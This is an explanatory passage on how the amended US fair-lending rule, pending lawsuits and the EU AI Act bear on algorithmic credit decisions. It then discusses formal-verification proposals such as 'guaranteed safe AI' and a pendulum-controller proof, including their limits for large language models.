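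Under the amended rule, a neutral input such as a postcode breaches the Act only if the lender uses it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Code alone can't show that intention. But suppose a bank deletes age after a failed check, searches for a new program and gets one that uses the retirement flag to refuse the same people. If the bank deploys that program anyway, its own test results from the repair could be evidence that it kept the proxy on purpose.

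The courts may still restore the effects test. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary*, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two more organisations filed a second lawsuit on 29 October. Perera (2026) reports in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that in November the CFPB asked the court in the first case to uphold the rule. Even if a court finds the amended rule invalid, lenders that followed it in good faith may have a defence for the period when it applied, under a provision of the Act cited in National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*.

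Even after the amendment, lenders can be liable for unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). A mortgage lender therefore still has reason to compare approval rates across groups, and a proof that its program ignores a protected characteristic doesn't show what those rates will be.

Comparing rates in advance requires a model of who will apply, and a lender could choose a model that makes its program look good. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish a population model, based for example on census data, and require organisations to measure their programs against it. This would make results comparable between lenders, although a national model might not describe a particular lender's applicants well.

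The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems include risk management, examination of the training data for possible bias, technical documentation and human oversight. A certificate of noninterference, which proves that a program ignores a factor, could form part of the documentation. The Act doesn't specifically require such a certificate, and having one wouldn't replace the other duties. EU equality law also distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The protected characteristics vary between fields such as employment and the supply of services.

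### Should high-stakes AI come with a proof?

In 2024, David Dalrymple and other researchers proposed extending formal guarantees to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

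Zhu and colleagues' pendulum is a small example of this approach, although it is older than the proposal. The world model consists of equations for the pendulum's motion. The specification requires the angle, and the angular speed in degrees, to stay between −90 and 90 if both start between −20 and 20. To prove this, the verifier looks for a function E of the pendulum's state that meets three conditions:

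- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

If such a function exists, E can never become positive, so the pendulum can never reach an unsafe state.

One objection is that the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Zhu and colleagues simplified the equations of motion and divided time into short steps, so their proof applies to an approximation of the pendulum. Careful measurement can show whether that approximation is close enough. It is much harder to write an adequate model of how a lending system affects a city's housing market, or of how people will respond to a general-purpose assistant.

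The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A 90-degree limit would be useless for a self-balancing vehicle carrying a passenger, so Zhu and colleagues also consider a 30-degree limit, which requires a new program and a new proof. "Age never changes the decision" is unusually easy to write as a formula, and checking it requires only a list of admissible inputs. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the bank treats its customers fairly", and the postcode example shows that two reasonable attempts to write one can conflict.

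Scale is another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues found that the best network verifiers of 2019 couldn't handle a network that controls a system for an unlimited time, so they verified a program instead. Tools have since improved, and some, such as SViM, can handle large tree ensembles. But large language models have billions of learned numbers and accept almost any text as input, so proving something about everything such a model might do is far harder.

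A more practical approach is to let a language model write a small program, prove what matters about the program, and deploy only the program. The proof then doesn't have to cover the language model. This works for a loan rule with a few numerical inputs. But if the decision depends on reading applicants' letters, the system will probably need a neural network again to interpret the text.
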